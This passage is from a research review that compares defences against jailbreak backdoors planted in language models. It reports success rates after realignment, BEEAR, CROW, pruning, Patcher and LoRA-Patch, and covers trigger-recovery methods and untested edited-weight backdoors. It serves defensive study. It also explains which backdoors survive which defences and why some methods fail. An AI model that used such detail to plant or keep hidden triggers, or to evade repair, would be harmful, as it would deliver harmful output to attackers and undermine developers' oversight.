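Defenders can also check an adapter's weights directly for signs of a backdoor. Lelle found a simple weight statistic that perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC fell to 65%, not much better than guessing. A test based on the classifiers' behaviour carried over better to the larger model, but these backdoors targeted a fixed label, so the result may not extend to jailbreak backdoors.

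### Earlier attacks after the same defences

The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that succeeded after each defence in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The first two backdoors were in Llama-3.1-8B, the poisoned-feedback one in Llama-2-7B and the Sleeper Agents one in Mistral-7B. A dash marks a combination the comparison did not include.

| Defence | Conventional fine-tuning | Cao and colleagues | Poisoned feedback | Sleeper Agents |
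|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 97.1 | 26.9 | 93.2 |
| Realignment | 0.0 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 92.0 |
| BEEAR | 0.5 | 3.8 | 38.9 | 0.0 |
| CROW | 7.2 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 59.5 |
| Pruning | 74.0 | 85.6 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 97.1 | 96.2 | – | – |
| Altered decoding | 88.5 | 95.7 | – | – |

Realignment removed the conventional backdoor completely and most of the one that Cao and colleagues had presented as persistent. Quantisation, which compresses the model, and changes to decoding, the process by which it picks its words, had almost no effect. Compressing a downloaded model for ordinary use is therefore unlikely to remove a backdoor.

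The Sleeper Agents model shows nearly the opposite pattern, since its backdoor survived realignment but not pruning. Part of the difference may come from the training data, the narrower set of test requests, or the starting model, Mistral-7B, which often complies with harmful requests even before tampering. Zhang and colleagues give no false-trigger rate for this model, so it is unclear how much of the 93.2% depended on the trigger.

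The 0.0% after pruning may also be because pruning damaged the model so much that it could not write a detailed harmful answer. When Min and colleagues used a different pruning method on Mistral models with refusal backdoors, the average helpfulness score fell from 5.2 to 2.8 out of 10.

#### Two conflicting results for BEEAR

Zhang and colleagues measured a higher success rate after BEEAR than before it for backdoors planted through poisoned feedback. Zeng and colleagues had reported that BEEAR cut the rate from 95.0% to 0.8% on one model with 25% of its feedback data poisoned, and from 91.7% to 0.8% on another. Zhang and colleagues may have tested different models, and the two studies used different judges.

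BEEAR may also have made the answers more usable. Poisoned-feedback models often reply with only a few words of agreement, which don't count as successes under Zhang and colleagues' strict judge. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, BEEAR raised the helpfulness score of one such model from 3.0 to 4.1. If some of the backdoor survived, better-written answers could raise the success rate under a strict judge. Reading the answers from before and after the repair would show whether this happened.

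BEEAR also left a success rate of 89.9% on one variant of JailbreakLoRA, the adapter attack whose models answered almost every harmful request with or without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues' procedure uses the model's own untriggered answers as examples of safe behaviour, and with this variant those answers would mostly have been harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because BEEAR cut the success rate of the other variant to 0.5%, even though that model also often answered harmful requests without the trigger.

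#### The price of stronger defences

Zhang and colleagues' own newer attack withstood all the defences at their standard settings. Longer realignment cut its success rate to 4.3%, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell from 47.2% to 38.1%. Pruning half the weights cut the success rate to 0.9% and the MMLU-Pro score to 21.8%. Even the standard realignment lowered the score to 42.3%.

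### Repairing a model after one bad answer

A developer may learn of a backdoor only when someone reports a harmful answer. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, start from one such report, consisting of the prompt $x$ and the answer $r$. They assume that the answer depends much more on the trigger than on the rest of the prompt. For each token, with internal representation $e_i$, Patcher calculates

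$$S_i = \left\|\nabla_{e_i}\left(-\log P_\theta(r\mid x)\right)\right\|$$

which measures how much a small change to that token would affect the probability of the reported answer. It then sorts the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. Between 81% and 91% of the tokens it selected really belonged to the trigger, and it usually found more than 90% of the trigger's tokens.

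Patcher then trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without the suspected trigger. Two penalties keep the model close to its previous behaviour, one on harmless prompts and one on harmful prompts without the trigger. The defender needs about 300 clean examples and access to the weights.

Gao and colleagues tested five ways of poisoning fine-tuning data on Llama-3.1-8B, with four ordinary tasks such as classifying news and solving maths problems. The repair method Patcher cut the attacks' success rate from between 91% and 99% to at most 5% in all 20 combinations. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by one to five percentage points. Patcher also worked against several attacks designed to evade it, though one needed a second round of repair. When Gao and colleagues used ROME for the repair instead, the attacks still succeeded at least 91% of the time, perhaps because correcting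 one answer is too narrow a change.

When Gao and colleagues left out the examples with the trigger, the attack's success rate stayed between 88% and 96%. The toy model predicts this, because the attacker's training data had already taught the language model to refuse ordinary harmful requests. The result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' result for realignment, but Patcher's penalties tie the model to its backdoored version. Zhang and colleagues describe no such restraint, and their realignment was strong enough to damage the model's knowledge. Without Patcher's penalties, refusal training reduced accuracy on a two-way sentiment task to 49%, no better than guessing.

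The main obstacle in practice is that an attacker who types the trigger has no reason to report that it worked. The developer would have to find the harmful answer some other way, such as by monitoring the model's output.

### Repairing a downloaded adapter

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who trusts the base model but not an adapter made by a stranger. The defender can therefore use the base model as a clean reference, which most other defences lack. At each layer, the method calculates a refusal direction by subtracting the average internal state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Poisoned adapters moved this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did.

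LoRA-Patch leaves all the weights alone and corrects the model while it runs. In the last eight layers, it changes the internal state $h$ to

$$\hat h = h + \alpha_b b + \alpha_o o$$

where $b$ is the trusted model's refusal direction, $o$ is the part of the adapted model's direction that $b$ doesn't account for, and the two $\alpha$ values set the strength of the correction. Preparing it takes less than 20 seconds.

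The table shows percentages averaged over five attacks. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the adapters had been trained to solve.

| Model | Success before | Success after CROW | Success after LoRA-Patch | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8 | 74.6 | 39.0 | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 71.7 | 40.2 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
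| Mistral-7B | 78.2 | 78.6 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 57.4 |

LoRA-Patch roughly halved the attacks' success rate with little loss of accuracy, but a backdoor that still works 40% of the time remains useful to an attacker who can try again. With adapters trained for a commonsense quiz instead of maths, the success rate on Mistral-7B fell only from 78.6% to 71.1%. Against adapters trained with the defence in mind, the average relative reduction in success rate on Llama-3-8B shrank from 56% to 22%.

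When general instructions replaced maths questions as the harmless examples, the average success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 39% to 23%, so the main results may understate what the method can do.

CROW barely helped in these tests, although it had cut the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' conventional backdoor to 7.2%. The difference may come from CROW's strength setting, which a defender has to guess, or from Huo and colleagues' choice to attack adapters that were also learning a task.

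Their attack success rate seems to count broken text as a successful attack. When they applied the correction to the early layers, accuracy on the maths problems fell to 0% and the attack success rate rose to 100%. A model that can no longer solve any of the problems is unlikely to give good instructions for a crime. The remaining 40% to 50% may therefore include some useless answers.

### Recovering the trigger

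A defender who knew the trigger could test the model directly and train the behaviour away. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a public contest to find the triggers in five Llama-2 models that they had poisoned through human feedback. Entrants received the models, the training data without the triggers and a clean reward model. For each poisoned model, they had to find a short string that could be added to any question to make the answer as harmful as possible.

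The organisers added up the average rewards for the five models, and a lower score meant more harmful answers. The score was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The top three of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. After the organisers gave hints about what the triggers looked like, one team found one trigger exactly and all but the final character of another.

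The two best teams searched for the triggers by comparing the five models, which all came from the same original and each had a different trigger. Real defenders rarely have such a set of models. The teams looked for tokens whose internal representations had changed unusually in one model. For four of the models, this let the winners narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. The third team did not make this comparison, but it used harmful answers from another poisoned model to guide its search.

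A string can make a backdoored model give harmful answers without being its trigger. For the fourth model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it. That string may have been an ordinary jailbreak, and a developer who trained the model to ignore it could leave the backdoor intact.

Searching for trigger words also fails when the defender guesses their position wrongly. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a defence that searches for a string at the end of the prompt. When given the trigger's correct length and position, that defence cut the attack's success rate to 3.3%. When the trigger was at the start, the rate stayed at 71.7%, while BEEAR cut it to 7.5% in far less time.

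#### Newer methods

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found that models with sleeper-agent backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, so a defender can get a model to reproduce pieces of them. Their scanner then checks which pieces cause the unusual patterns of attention and output that a trigger produces. Because it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, it is more promising for jailbreak backdoors than a search for one fixed output, although the published description concerns sleeper agents.

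*ToxScreen* (2026) also reports that defenders with realistic access can recover triggers, but not from directions in the model's internal state. The direction associated with a backdoor often differed from the one associated with the behaviour it produced. This is a reason for caution about defences that rely on such directions, though BEEAR and LoRA-Patch try to suppress a behaviour and don't need to identify the trigger. The tests used triggers of a few tokens. The researchers consider triggers more dangerous when they depend on the model recognising its situation, but haven't tested that kind yet.

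Longer triggers are harder for some methods to recover. In the classification tests of *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods sometimes recovered a one-token trigger but fell much further behind the best method when the trigger had three tokens.

### The missing tests on edited models

All the backdoors in these defence experiments were planted during training. Zeng and colleagues tested fine-tuning and poisoned feedback, and Yi and colleagues tested attacks at the same two stages. Min and colleagues and Huo and colleagues tested poisoned fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues discuss JailbreakEdit but did not include it in their comparison, and Gao and colleagues state that directly edited weights are outside Patcher's scope.

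Results for trained backdoors may not carry over to backdoors made by editing the model. These edits are calculated directly, without training on poisoned conversations, so the model may have no memorised examples for a scanner to extract. But edited models often revert to refusing partway through an answer, and even mild realignment might make this more common. BEEAR could also work, since it searches for a shift towards compliance regardless of how the attacker produced it.

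A defender who has the original weights could compare them with the edited ones. A ROME-style edit changes a single matrix in a very regular way, and restoring that matrix would remove the backdoor. Without the original weights, the defender would have to rely on the methods above. Running Zhang and colleagues' set of defences on a model edited with JailbreakEdit or null-space steering would test whether those methods work.
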